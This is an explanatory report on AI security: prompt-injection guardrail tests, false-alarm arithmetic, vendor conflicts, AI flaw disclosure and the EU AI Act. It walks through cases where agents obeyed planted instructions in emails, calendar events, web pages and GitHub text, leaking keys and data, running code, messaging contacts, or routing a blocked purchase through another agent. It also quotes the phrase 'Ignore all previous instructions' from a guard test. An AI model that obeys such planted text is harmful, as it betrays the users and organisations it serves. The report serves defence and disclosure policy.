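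NIST's *NICE Releases NICE Framework Components v2.1.0* announced an updated AI security entry in December 2025. NIST's *NICE Framework Change Logs* show that the next update, in April 2026, added a work role for supply chain risk but none for AI security. NIST expects to add AI-related tasks and skills to its work roles. Until it does, a certificate in AI security can show that somebody has passed an exam, but employers have no agreed official job description to measure it against. They would probably learn more from an anonymised report of a previous test, if the report shows how often each attack worked.

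According to Help Net Security, employers asked for AI skills in 28.5% of cyber security job advertisements in the G7 countries between October 2025 and March 2026, up from 14.2% a year earlier. In the US, the median advertised pay for these jobs was 14.9% higher than for cyber security jobs overall. The SANS Institute, a training company, lists salaries of up to $220,000 for AI red team specialists, according to ITPro's *AI is changing team structures in cybersecurity and creating new roles*.

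These figures don't separate people who secure AI from people who use AI to do security work, and the second group is probably much larger. A count of specialist firms gives a better idea of how small the field is. DSIT's *UK Cyber Security Sectoral Analysis 2026* (2026) identified 32 firms in the UK that focus mainly or entirely on securing AI. They had an estimated 417 full-time staff, an average of 13 per firm, and the total was up 51% from a year earlier. The count leaves out specialists inside AI developers, banks and general security firms, so the real total is higher, but nobody seems to know by how much.

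There is less evidence of a general shortage of cyber security staff. The UK government's *Cyber security skills in the UK labour market 2025*, which relies mostly on 2024 data, put the yearly shortfall at 3,800 people in a workforce of about 143,000. Two years earlier the estimate was 11,100. Advertisements for core cyber security jobs fell by 33% in 2024. But 28% of cyber security firms said their own staff lacked technical skills, up from 18% in the 2021 report, and 65% expected to need more AI skills within a year. The problem appears to be a lack of skills more than a lack of staff.

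Employers aren't making it easy to learn those skills on the job. Only 17% of UK job advertisements in 2024 were open to people with less than a year's experience, down from 25% in 2022. In the G7 data, junior titles made up 0.7% of advertisements. In China, by contrast, Ren and colleagues found that students and recent graduates did much of the red teaming, sometimes as part-time interns. Neither approach is likely to produce many experienced specialists soon.

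Organisations without specialists can outsource the work, as 31% of UK businesses do with some of their cyber security. Of these businesses, 23% weren't confident that they could judge whether a provider was good value. This should worry buyers of AI protection, because it is harder to tell whether those products work.

### What the vendors sell

DSIT counted 111 firms in the UK that explicitly offered security for AI systems, up from 66 a year earlier. Their websites most often mention protecting models (57%), advice (43%) and protecting running systems and infrastructure (41%). Only 21% mention red teaming and penetration testing, and 5% mention security for AI agents. One very small firm told the researchers that its AI jobs had risen from one to 14 or 15 in a year.

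| Product | What goes in | What comes out | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model scanner | The files of a model, before anyone runs it | A list of suspicious contents, such as hidden program code | Harmful behaviour that the model has learned |
| Guardrail | A message, a document or the model's answer | A score, and usually a decision to pass or block | Attacks worded like ordinary text |
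| Automated red teaming | Access to a system and a list of harms to attempt | Attacks that worked, with success rates | Attacks unlike those the tool generates |
| Runtime monitor | A record of what the system does, including its use of tools | Alerts, or an automatic stop | Harmful actions that look like normal work |

Model scanners are useful because some file formats allow a downloaded model to carry program code that runs as soon as somebody loads the model. A scanner can detect that code, much as antivirus software would. Searching for code does not reveal a backdoor planted by poisoning, because the backdoor consists only of the model's learned numbers. An organisation that rents its model over the internet has no file to scan.

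Automated red teaming tools use one program, often a language model, to write variations on an attack and another to judge whether they worked. Of the 15 red teamers Ren and colleagues count in this part of their study, 11 had high hopes for such tools but didn't rely on them, and some called them inaccurate. OpenAI's GPT-Red has since done far better than human contestants, so their distrust of the tools' ability to find attacks may be out of date. Judging the results remains harder to automate, for the reasons Microsoft's team gives.

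### How well guardrails detect attacks

Researchers have tested guardrails more than the other products. Most commercial and free guardrails against prompt injection are small models trained on examples of attacks and harmless text. They give each passage a score between 0 and 1 and typically block anything above 0.5.

Heimann, Taylor and Jacob (2026), in *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions*, tested 11 of these guards on legal contracts. All three work at Ivo AI, which makes contract review software, so they approached the guards from a buyer's perspective. The other party writes the contract under review and may want the software to overlook something. The researchers first ran the guards on 683 of the company's contracts and 510 public ones with no attack added, then inserted nine kinds of hostile instruction into 60 contracts from each collection. The table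 shows some of the results.

| Guard | Company contracts wrongly flagged | Public contracts wrongly flagged | Attacks caught in public contracts, allowing 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI, version 2 | 60.6% | 42.6% | 2.0% |
| ProtectAI, version 1 | 0.6% | 2.4% | 3.3% |
| Horizon Labs | 15.4% | 11.8% | 31.5% |
| PIGuard | 8.6% | 12.0% | 31.3% |
| Meta's Prompt Guard 2 (larger model) | 1.0% | 0.2% | 23.9% |
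| Five simple text rules | 0.3% | 0% | 22.2% (at their only setting) |

The five text rules are a list of suspicious phrasings that needed no training, and no guard was better than them on both false alarms and detection. Two guards that aren't in the table flagged every public contract. ProtectAI's second version raised about 100 times as many false alarms on the company's contracts as its first, so a newer version isn't necessarily better.

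Longer documents cause more false alarms because most of the guards split a contract into passages of 512 tokens and flag the whole document if any passage looks suspicious. If a guard had an independent 1% chance of wrongly flagging each passage, it would wrongly flag about 26% of documents with 30 passages (1 − 0.99^30).

Heimann and colleagues tested what the guards were reacting to with 504 sentences that varied wording and purpose separately. Putting "Ignore all previous instructions" in front of a sentence raised the larger Prompt Guard 2 model's average score by 0.90, from a baseline of 0.04. Seven of the 11 guards scored an instruction lower when it was addressed to an AI system than when it was addressed to "you", although a contract that gives orders to an AI reviewer is much more suspicious. The guards had mostly learned what attacks usually sound like, so an attack written in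 legal language has a good chance of getting past them.

Large language models did much better as detectors. Claude Opus 4.8 didn't flag any of the 1,193 clean contracts. When the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 read everything and Opus rechecked whatever Haiku flagged, the two caught 90% of the attacks in the company's contracts with no false alarms, at less than a sixth of the cost of using Opus alone. However, the attacks were written in advance and not adapted to beat these detectors. An attacker can try to fool a language model that checks documents, because it also reads the attacker's text.

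Results on web pages are weaker. In *BrowseSafe++* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 had the fewest false alarms of the leading models, but it still wrongly flagged between 3.8% and 4.8% of harmless pages, depending on the form in which it received them. Across 15 models, in 74% of the cases where a model followed a hidden instruction, it had identified that instruction as an attack in a separate test. A vendor's claim that its model recognises an attack can therefore be true even if its agent would follow the attacker's instructions.

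Other tests give false-alarm rates of the same order:

- A research defence in *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) wrongly interfered with 5.7% of legitimate documents, or about one in 18. Most of them contained text that reads like instructions, such as technical manuals.
- In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), IBM's Granite guard wrongly flagged 1.8% of harmless prompts containing one suspicious word, and 10.6% of those containing three. The new guard that the paper proposes flagged none, so its developers had an interest in the comparison.
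- *MUZZLE* (2026) took hidden instructions that an automated attacker had found and showed them to several well-known guards. Detection reached 60% at best, although the guards' own developers had reported nearly perfect results.

Buyers may also not know which classifier a security product contains. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) treats LLM Guard, a toolkit for scanning prompts and responses, as an established safeguard. The tested version used ProtectAI's second classifier, which flagged 61% of Ivo's clean contracts.

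### Why most alarms are false

A filter that catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags only 1% of harmless messages is better than most of the guards above, but its usefulness depends on how common attacks are. If 100 of a million messages are attacks, the filter catches 95 of them and wrongly flags 9,999 harmless messages. That makes 10,094 alarms, of which fewer than one in 100 are real.

The general formula, with a for the share of messages that are attacks, d for the share of attacks the filter catches and f for the share of harmless messages it wrongly flags, is:

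share of alarms that are real = (d × a) / (d × a + f × (1 − a))

Because attacks are so rare, the false-alarm rate matters far more than the detection rate. A filter that caught all 100 attacks would still raise 9,999 false alarms. In the next table, the detection rate stays at 95% and only the false-alarm rate changes.

| Harmless messages wrongly flagged | False alarms | Real alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
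|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49,995 | 95 | 0.2% |
| 1% | 9,999 | 95 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 95 | 8.7% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 95 | 49% |

Spending two minutes on each of the 10,094 alarms would take one person about nine working weeks. In practice, people who find 99 false alarms in a row stop looking carefully. Letting the filter block messages automatically avoids this work but loses 9,999 legitimate messages, a few of which might be from tenants reporting burst pipes.

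False alarms are easier to manage when attacks are more common or there are fewer messages. If 1% of the messages were attacks, the same filter would raise 9,500 real alarms and 9,900 false ones, so nearly half would be real. A company that receives 50,000 messages a year, with attacks as rare as in the original example, would get about 500 false alarms and five real ones, or about ten alarms a week, which is few enough for someone to read.

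An organisation can also reduce the disruption from false alarms. It can recheck only the flagged messages with a better detector, as in Heimann and colleagues' test, although this helps less if both detectors make the same mistakes. It can also treat an alarm as a reason for caution instead of blocking the message. For example, the property company's agent could lose access to the accounts system whenever it reads a flagged message and only draft a reply for staff. A false alarm would then cause a few minutes' delay.

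Runtime monitoring works better when it targets rare actions. An inbox agent reads thousands of harmless emails that sound like instructions, but it should almost never try to change a contractor's bank details. An alert on that action would produce few false alarms, though it would miss an attacker who only wanted to mislead staff.

### Who supplies the evidence

Much of the information about this market comes from companies that gain when customers are worried. The job advertisement figures come from a consortium founded by Cisco, which sells security products. The salary figures come from SANS, which trains people for those jobs. NIST's *Shaping the Future of the Cyber Workforce in the Age of AI* (2026), a public webinar, presented workforce research by ISC2, which sells certifications. The figures may still be right, but any errors probably favour these companies' interests.

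*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, is unusually open about its conflicts of interest. It discloses that three of its authors work for Irregular, which sells red teaming and audits to AI developers and governments, and that several of its recommendations could expand the market for those services. Other recommendations closely match the products of a second company, Watertight AI. Readers can discount the advice accordingly, but a rule that excluded everyone with a financial interest would exclude much of the expertise, because most people who know how to test AI systems do it for a living.

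A related conflict arises when the company that makes a model also sells or gives away the tools for testing it. Microsoft tests its own AI products with PyRIT, which it also offers to others. Meta makes both the Llama models and the Prompt Guard filters. These companies know their models best, and anyone can inspect PyRIT because it is open source. But a tool's maker chooses which attacks the tool includes, so a customer who tests a developer's model with that developer's tool may get accurate results that cover only the attacks the developer selected. The developer can also decide which of its own results to publish.

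Outside testers can reduce the conflict of interest without removing it. AI developers helped to sponsor Gray Swan's contest, which tested their models, and Gray Swan sells security. The organisers hid the models' names and shuffled them for each participant, so nobody could go easier on a sponsor. Publishing the method probably does more for credibility than declaring independence.

### Testing a vendor's claims

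David C of the NCSC advises buyers to beware of any product whose vendor claims it can "stop" prompt injection, and to look for vendors who understand how their products reduce the risk, because he argues that some risk will always remain. He particularly distrusts lists of banned phrases, because an attacker can always rephrase. The contract tests suggest that many trained guards have a similar weakness, even though they cost more than a list.

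A vendor's headline detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate at the same setting, the kind of text used and the effort the attackers made. Buyers can measure some of this themselves. The property company could search a few months of old emails for real attacks, then run the filter over the rest with blocking switched off and count how many it flags. By the rule of thumb used earlier, no false alarms in 3,000 harmless emails would mean a true rate of up to about 0.1%. Confirming a rate of 0.01% or lower would take about 30,000 harmless emails with no false alarms. The company would have to repeat the trial when the vendor changes the classifier.

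Measuring how well a filter detects attacks is harder, because the company has few real attacks to test it on. It can hire a red teamer to write some, preferably one who can see the filter's responses and try again. Nasr and colleagues broke filters this way, which shows that repeated attempts make a large difference. If a vendor doesn't let customers run such tests or publish the results, that is a reason to choose another vendor.

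Conformity assessment, a check that a product or system meets a standard, could eventually spare small buyers some of this work. Wired-Gov reported in January 2026 that ETSI's companion document for these assessments, TS 104 216, was still in development. A guardrail built on a trained model is an AI system, so its vendor could in principle be assessed like any other developer.

Such an assessment could show whether the vendor had followed the standard's rules on testing and record-keeping. The standard sets no success rates, so a certificate based on it wouldn't show the property company how many attacks the filter would miss or how many tenants' emails it would block.

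## How a weakness is reported and fixed

The property company's tester might find an email that gets the inbox agent to submit new bank details for a contractor in two tries out of 40. The company can remove the agent's access to that form the same afternoon, but only the vendor can change the product, and its other customers use the same agent. Someone has to tell the vendor and convince it that the problem is real, and the other customers need a warning that doesn't teach attackers how to carry out the attack.

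### The routine for ordinary software

Software companies call their procedure for reporting and fixing weaknesses coordinated vulnerability disclosure. *Vulnerability Disclosure and Management for AI/ML Systems*, a 2021 Stanford working paper by Dempsey and Grotto, describes how it works. The finder, often an independent researcher, reports the flaw privately to the vendor and keeps quiet long enough to give the vendor a reasonable chance to fix it. The vendor checks the report, writes a patch and publishes it with a notice to users. Some vendors pay for reports through bug bounties.

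A reported flaw usually gets a number in a public list called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), so that everyone knows they are discussing the same flaw. A separate score from 0 to 10 rates its severity. CVE numbers also matter in contracts, because people often take a requirement to patch all known vulnerabilities to mean every flaw with a CVE number.

According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026), Anthropic currently publishes flaws that it finds in other people's software after 90 days. For reports sent from January 2027, it will allow 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others. If nobody answers within 15 days, it will aim to bring in an outside coordinator. Once a patch is out, it will hold back the full technical details for another 30 days to give users time to install it.

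Anthropic is shortening these deadlines because the old ones were based on the assumption that people fix flaws at human speed and that nobody else is likely to find the same flaw soon. Keeping a flaw secret protects users only while the vendor is working on a fix and attackers don't know about the flaw, and an AI weakness may have no fix.

### Where the routine strains

A vendor may fail to confirm a real weakness if the attack works only some of the time. If the tester's email works one time in 20, an engineer who tries it ten times has a 60% chance of seeing it fail every time (0.95^10). The engineer would need about 59 tries for a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once. Vendors can therefore easily dismiss a report by mistake if it doesn't include a success rate and a number of tries.

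To deal with this, OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty, launched in March 2026, accepts reports of prompt injections by third parties only if the behaviour occurs at least 50% of the time, according to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse*. The threshold saves staff from investigating flukes, but it would exclude the tester's email, which works well under half the time, even though an attacker could send it 50 times.

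Another difficulty is that many products share the same flaw. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* describes how the researcher Aonan Guan used one technique against three coding agents that work on GitHub, a Microsoft-owned site where programmers store and discuss code. He hid instructions in text that each agent would read, and got it to reveal passwords or access keys.

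| Agent | Where Guan put the instructions | Payment | How the vendor responded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review | The title of a proposed code change | $100 | Raised its severity score from 9.3 to 9.4 and updated its documentation |
| Google's Gemini CLI Action | A fake "trusted" section in a discussion | Undisclosed | Paid for the report |
| GitHub's Copilot Agent | A comment that people reading the page can't see | $500 | First called it a known issue that it couldn't reproduce |

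None of the three vendors published an advisory or requested a CVE number. Some users keep an older version of these tools on purpose, and without a CVE number their security scanners won't flag it. Companies that make similar agents also had no official notice to learn from. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in July four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days, all through the same underlying flaw.

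It isn't obvious who should receive a report about a shared flaw. Dempsey and Grotto cite researchers at Carnegie Mellon University who looked at whether machine learning flaws could get CVE numbers. A trained model usually has an owner, but many weaknesses are in common methods that nobody owns. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) proposes a Disclosure Coordination Center to pass reports on to everyone affected.

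Dempsey and Grotto point out that a developer may be unable to fix an AI weakness however long the researcher waits to publish it. *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection* (2025) compares prompt injections to malware. People who find a new virus share its fingerprint publicly as soon as possible so that others can block it, rather than privately reporting the virus to Microsoft as a flaw in Windows. On this view, researchers should report flaws in how an agent is built, not each sentence that fools it.

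Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* draws a similar line. Transluce, which evaluates AI systems, gives developers advance warning of security vulnerabilities, and its definition of these requires, among other things, that a specific and feasible fix exists. It handles most other problems as "behavioral flaws". Read strictly, the definition would exclude a prompt injection that nobody knows how to fix, although it may do as much damage as one that is easy to fix. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, expects that vendors' inability to secure their systems will shift more of the work of fixing and mitigating flaws to users.

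The vendor and the finder may disagree about whether there is a flaw. *Coordinated Disclosure for AI* (2024) defines a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside the intent and scope of the model's design, and proposes an adjudication process to decide which reports are valid. Developers write down the intent and scope, which gives them a lot of influence over what counts as a flaw, so the process would need adjudicators who don't work for them.

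A dispute in June 2026 shows how much the parties can disagree about the severity of a weakness. Amazon had found a jailbreak that let Anthropic's Claude Fable write proofs of concept, small programs that demonstrate a flaw in other software. According to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026), the security executive Katie Moussouris read Amazon's findings and concluded that the prompts supported defensive work and didn't involve mass exploitation. Security teams and attackers both use proofs of concept, so the same output can look like a serious failure or a useful service. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no agreed way to describe how severe a jailbreak is.

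### Five months to fix EchoLeak

The best-known prompt injection flaw in a commercial product went through most of the normal steps. It was in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Word, Outlook and Teams. *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) reports that researchers at Aim Security, a start-up that sells protection for AI systems, spent about three months studying how Copilot works. In January 2025 they found that an attacker could steal a company's data by sending an employee one email.

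The security company Aim reported a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot, which it called EchoLeak, to Microsoft's security response centre. The attack began with an email that looked harmless but contained hidden instructions for Copilot. Copilot scanned an employee's mail in the background, read the instructions, searched internal files and pulled out sensitive data. It then concealed where the instructions had come from. The employee didn't have to click on anything or even open the message.

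Microsoft accepted responsibility for fixing the flaw. It tried a first fix in April and found further problems in May. Aim waited for the full fix before publishing on 11 June. Adir Gruss, Aim's co-founder, considered five months very long for a flaw like this. He said it took time to involve the right teams at Microsoft and explain the new kind of attack to them.

The flaw got a CVE number and, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, a severity score of 9.3. The public record, GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), has only a dash for the affected version, presumably because Microsoft runs Copilot on its own computers and updates it for everyone. Customers had nothing to install, which made the fix easier than for ordinary software, where many users install patches late or never.

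Microsoft says that nobody exploited the flaw and that no customers were affected. Microsoft is best placed to know this, but it also has the strongest interest in saying so. Victims would also find it hard to notice an attack that hides its own source.

Microsoft closed this route and added other defences. It didn't remove the cause, which Gruss describes as agents handling trusted and untrusted data in the same "thought process". For five months, customers didn't know about a risk they could have reduced themselves, for instance by stopping Copilot from reading mail from outside the company. Microsoft couldn't safely have published the details of the attack in January. But a general warning that outside email might manipulate Copilot would have given attackers little information and remained useful after the fix.

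### A report that Anthropic declined

In February 2026 LayerX, a company that sells browser security, published details of a flaw that Anthropic had decided not to fix. The flaw is in Claude Desktop Extensions, which let Anthropic's assistant use other programs on a person's computer. The extensions run with that person's full privileges and without a sandbox to contain them. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix*, the researchers asked Claude to check their latest calendar events and "take care of it". One of the events contained instructions, and Claude treated the request as permission to carry them out. An attacker could use such an event to run any code on the victim's computer.

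LayerX's *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* counts 50 affected extensions and gives the flaw the maximum score of 10, based on LayerX's own assessment.

Anthropic replied that the flaw "falls outside our current threat model". It described the extensions as local development tools that users choose, configure and grant permissions to. A spokesperson added that the victim must have deliberately installed the tools and allowed them to run without a permission prompt. The spokesperson said users should be as careful with them as with any other third-party software.

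That is a reasonable argument. A person who installs a program that can run code, and then turns off the confirmation step, has taken a risk the developer can't undo. If Anthropic restored the confirmation for everyone, it would remove a choice some programmers want. Most software makers would also decline a report that a user can install something dangerous.

However, the user agreed separately to a calendar extension that reads events and another extension that runs code when the user wants it to. Nobody asked the user whether strangers who send calendar invitations should be able to run code too. The danger comes from Claude combining the tools by itself, which Anthropic is better placed than most users to anticipate. Anthropic could keep the permission and still require confirmation whenever Claude has just read something from outside. Roy Paz, who led the research at LayerX, said that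 AI companies don't see themselves as responsible for the security of people using their products, and called for a clear shared-responsibility model.

EchoLeak and the calendar attack both relied on text from a stranger that an assistant was bound to read. They differed in who gave the assistant its access. Microsoft built Copilot's access to mail and files into the product, whereas Claude's users added the extensions. A vendor's willingness to accept a report therefore seems to depend on who set up the access, and organisations that connect their own tools should expect vendors to hold them responsible for the result.

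Sometimes a vendor acknowledges a weakness without promising to eliminate it. The security firm Zenity reported weaknesses in OpenAI's Atlas browser in January 2026. Gulf News' *WhatsApp warning* describes how Zenity's researchers got the browser's agent to read a web page with hidden instructions, which made the agent message every contact in the user's WhatsApp account. The message invited each contact to sign up at the same kind of page, so the attack could spread. OpenAI said it had strengthened Atlas's protections and called prompt injection an area of active research.

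Zenity also tried to make Atlas buy a tablet on Amazon. OpenAI's safeguards stopped the purchase, so the researchers had Atlas ask Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, to complete it, and Rufus did. Rufus needed no hidden instructions, because completing a purchase for a signed-in customer is part of its normal function. A researcher could report this to either company, and each could plausibly reply that its product had worked correctly.

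### Adapting the routine or replacing it

Dempsey and Grotto thought in 2021 that the existing routine could take in AI. Since AI models are software, and attacks on them threaten the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system, their weaknesses already fit the usual definitions. But people tended to treat AI as a separate subject. As Dempsey (2021), in *Managing the Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities of Artificial Intelligence*, puts the dilemma, AI shouldn't need a special mention, but without one many organisations won't realise that the rules cover it. The two therefore recommended naming AI explicitly:

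- Companies and public bodies should state that their disclosure policies cover training data, algorithms and models.
- CISA should confirm that its 2020 directive, which obliges US federal agencies to have such policies, includes AI systems.
- NIST should mention AI weaknesses in its guidance on the software supply chain, and a product's list of components should include any ready-made model inside it.
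- The White House budget office should follow through on a 2020 order that required agencies to find insecure uses of AI and correct or retire them.
- The government should perhaps fund work on managing AI weaknesses that have no CVE number.

They didn't expect disclosure to solve the problem. Where no fix exists, they wanted organisations to limit the damage or take the system out of use, and to assume that a model is vulnerable even if nobody has reported a flaw in it.

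Companies have been slow to publish disclosure policies that mention AI, although this is the easiest step and takes little more than a paragraph on a website. Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined 264 AI vendors and found that 36% had no established disclosure policy and only 18% mentioned AI risks. A policy that doesn't mention AI may still cover it, as Dempsey and Grotto would argue, but a researcher with an unusual finding can't be sure that it does.

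Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, think that adapting the old routine is "doomed to fail". They list seven differences between AI security and ordinary security:

- Models and data are often secret, so outsiders can't check a report the way they can inspect published software.
- The weaknesses are already known and affect almost every model. It is more useful to learn which ones attackers are exploiting.
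- An attack can take the form of a single input, so there may be too many incidents for engineers, lawyers and press officers to handle one by one.
- Defences are immature, so a deadline for fixing a flaw may mean little.
- It can be impossible to prove whether the data, the model or the code caused a failure.
- The same model has many uses. Confusing red with green matters far more in a self-driving car than at a supermarket checkout that sorts apples.
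- Attackers can reach the same goal in different ways, for example by stealing a model's file or by copying the model through queries, and practitioners often don't distinguish between them.

Bieringer and colleagues suggest that a company could protect its secrets by demonstrating the cause of an incident on a public model instead of its own. Organisations could also collect harmful inputs and share them in batches, called disclosure datasets, for every developer to use when it next strengthens its systems. An independent body would receive the reports, verify them and keep sensitive details private. Bieringer and colleagues would rather not give this job to a national government, citing April 2025, when US funding for the operator of the CVE list was about to run out. They also reject insurers for the role.

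"Doomed" seems too strong, because the old routine worked for EchoLeak, though slowly. Microsoft owned the product, could close the route the data took, and could assign the flaw a number. The routine suits flaws in how a particular product is put together, but the batches make more sense for the endless supply of sentences that fool a model.

Nasr and colleagues showed that models trained on known attacks often fail against new ones, so developers who rely on the previous batch will always be somewhat behind. Bieringer and colleagues don't resolve this problem, and nobody has yet shown that sharing attacks in batches makes systems safer. Of the nine collections of AI incidents that Bieringer and colleagues reviewed, only three accepted direct submissions, and most drew on media reports and research papers.

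### What researchers risk

The reporting process fails if researchers are afraid to look for weaknesses. Laws in the United States and elsewhere forbid unauthorised access to other people's computers, so a researcher who attacks a system without permission may face criminal charges or a lawsuit. The main US law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Dempsey and Grotto note that the Supreme Court's 2021 decision in *Van Buren v. United States* largely removed the fear that breaking a website's terms of service was a crime under that act. In 2022 the Department of Justice also told federal prosecutors not to charge security research done in good faith.

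A company can close the account of a researcher who breaks its terms of service, or sue for breach of contract. This is probably the main risk for somebody who types jailbreaks into their own chatbot account. Planting instructions that other people's agents will read, or extracting working access keys as Guan did, looks much more like ordinary hacking, and researchers who do this have a stronger need for permission in advance. The federal charging policy protects people who look for security flaws, so it may also matter whether a jailbreak counts as one.

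Companies can remove much of this uncertainty with a safe harbour, a promise not to pursue researchers who follow certain rules. Longpre and Appel want legal protection for independent researchers, along with standard flaw reports and rewards. HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other companies, introduced a safe harbour template for AI research in January 2026. According to Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing* (2026), an organisation that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, take no legal action and grant limited exemptions from its terms of service. It also agrees to support researchers if a third party brings a claim against them over authorised work.

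Only HackerOne's customers can adopt the template, and it covers only systems they own or control. The second limit is serious for agents, which are useful because they act on other companies' systems. A promise from OpenAI couldn't have authorised Zenity to send WhatsApp messages or buy things on Amazon.

Individual developers have granted narrower permissions. OpenAI invites reports of prompt injection, data theft and harmful actions by its agents, but accepts general jailbreaks only through occasional private programmes. Anthropic has opened a programme on HackerOne for reporting jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 that could help with cyber attacks.

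Governments have done more for their own systems than for commercial ones. US federal agencies must publish disclosure policies, but these give no permission to test a private company's model. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) found that none of ten US state bills on advanced AI had a safe harbour for researchers who use AI. One of the bills, in Michigan, requires large developers to plan for cyber attacks that a model carries out or assists. This gives them a reason to block anyone whose prompts look like hacking, including researchers. Recommendations from CSET and Stanford after a 2022 workshop also cover anti-hacking law.

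### Why companies don't give everyone permission

OpenAI requires researchers to use their own test accounts as the "victims" and forbids tests that put real accounts at risk. The WhatsApp experiment makes these rules easy to understand, since a message that spreads from contact to contact doesn't stop once the researcher has demonstrated the weakness.

Open permission to test models could also give attackers an excuse. A developer that sees someone trying thousands of ways to get malicious code out of a model can't easily tell whether they are a researcher, and a rule that protects everyone who claims good faith would make it harder to cut off attackers. Dempsey and Grotto observe that limiting the number of queries, a defence against model extraction, also makes a model harder to test.

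Some organisations start a disclosure programme without enough staff to handle the reports, and AI systems can give rise to an almost unlimited number of them. If every sentence that fooled a model earned a reward, a developer could pay for thousands of versions of one weakness. OpenAI requires each reported weakness to have a clear remedy, which keeps the numbers down. But this also means that the weaknesses nobody can fix, which customers most need to know about, are the least likely to qualify.

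These reasons justify rules about accounts, data and the number of attempts, but they are weak grounds for threatening someone who has followed those rules. A developer that bans careful testers still has to deal with attackers who ignore its terms of service.

The property company's tester is in an easier position than an independent researcher because the company has agreed to the test. But the agent runs on the vendor's platform and probably uses a third company's model, and neither of those companies has agreed to it. The property company should get written permission from both before the test starts, and ask the vendor where to send the results and how soon it will answer. The best time to ask is before signing the contract, when the vendor still wants the sale.

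## What the law already requires

The property company can write security duties into its contract with the vendor. A few duties apply regardless of the contract, and most of those that explicitly cover attacks on AI come from the European Union. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, regulates AI systems according to the risks of their use, and the EU's Cyber Resilience Act regulates the security of software and connected devices. The AI Act covers companies anywhere that sell AI systems in the EU or whose systems produce outputs used there, as the law firm Cooley explains. A British firm that sells AI recruitment software to employers in Dublin therefore has to follow it.

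The AI Act's main rules on attacks are in Article 15. They don't apply yet, and for recruitment software they won't until December 2027.

### The attacks that Article 15 names

*Article 15*, published in full by the European Commission, covers the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of "high-risk" AI systems. Paragraph 5 requires these systems to resist attempts by unauthorised outsiders to exploit their vulnerabilities and change their use, outputs or performance. The provider, the company that develops a system and sells it under its own name, must take technical measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks. Where appropriate, the measures must cover five problems.

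| Term in Article 15 | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Manipulating the data a model learns from | Millions of emails sent to mislead a spam filter |
| Model poisoning | Manipulating ready-made components used in training | A downloaded model with a hidden backdoor |
| Adversarial examples or model evasion | Inputs designed to make the model err | Stickers on a stop sign |
| Confidentiality attacks | Not defined in the article | Recovering training data through queries |
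| Model flaws | Not defined in the article | A weakness in the model that an attacker can use |

Prompt injection isn't on the AI Act's list of attacks, because the Commission proposed the Act in 2021, a year before the attack was named. The Act probably covers it anyway, since instructions hidden in a CV are an input designed to make the model err. The list also isn't complete, because the required measures must "include" those on it. A provider could argue that the applicant wasn't "unauthorised", since the employer invited the CV. That argument seems weak, because the employer didn't invite the applicant to give its software instructions.

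Article 15 treats accidents separately from attacks. Paragraph 4 requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the two are hard to separate because a model's outputs can change unexpectedly with or without an attacker. A badly scanned CV and a CV with planted instructions might produce the same wrong ranking, but the provider would have to answer for them under different paragraphs.

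### Which systems and companies it covers

"High-risk" is a legal category that includes AI safety components in products such as medical devices, and systems used in eight areas listed in Mondaq's *EU AI Act*. One of these areas is employment, and the European Commission's *AI Act* gives CV-sorting software as an example.

The property company's inbox agent almost certainly falls outside the high-risk category, because answering tenants and booking repairs isn't in any of the eight areas. Article 15 wouldn't apply even if the company lost a lot of money to a fake invoice. The category also excludes face checks that only confirm a person's claimed identity, although fraudsters often attack them. The category depends on how badly a system could affect people's health, safety or rights, which is a sensible basis for a general AI law but a poor guide to which systems attackers will target.

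Within the category, the provider has the duty. For the recruitment assistant, this is the software firm, even though the weakness is in a model it rents from another company. Article 25 partly makes up for this by requiring the model company and the software firm to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the firm needs to comply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, added a fine for breaking this rule. A model company that refuses to explain how its model resists attacks could therefore be fined.

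An employer can become a provider without intending to. If it starts using a general-purpose chatbot to rank CVs, the chatbot becomes a high-risk system and the employer takes over the provider's duties. The chatbot's original maker must then help, for instance by disclosing known limitations and failure modes, unless it has clearly specified that customers must not turn the product into a high-risk system. Vendors have an incentive to include this restriction in their terms, so employers should check for it before using a chatbot to rank CVs.

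### What "appropriate" leaves open

Paragraph 1 requires an "appropriate level" of cybersecurity. Paragraph 5 requires technical solutions "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks", and requires measures against the listed attacks only "where appropriate". The law firm Lewis Silkin reads this as an element of proportionality, which seems right. A tool that ranks applicants for a thousand jobs needs more protection than one that a family business uses twice a year.

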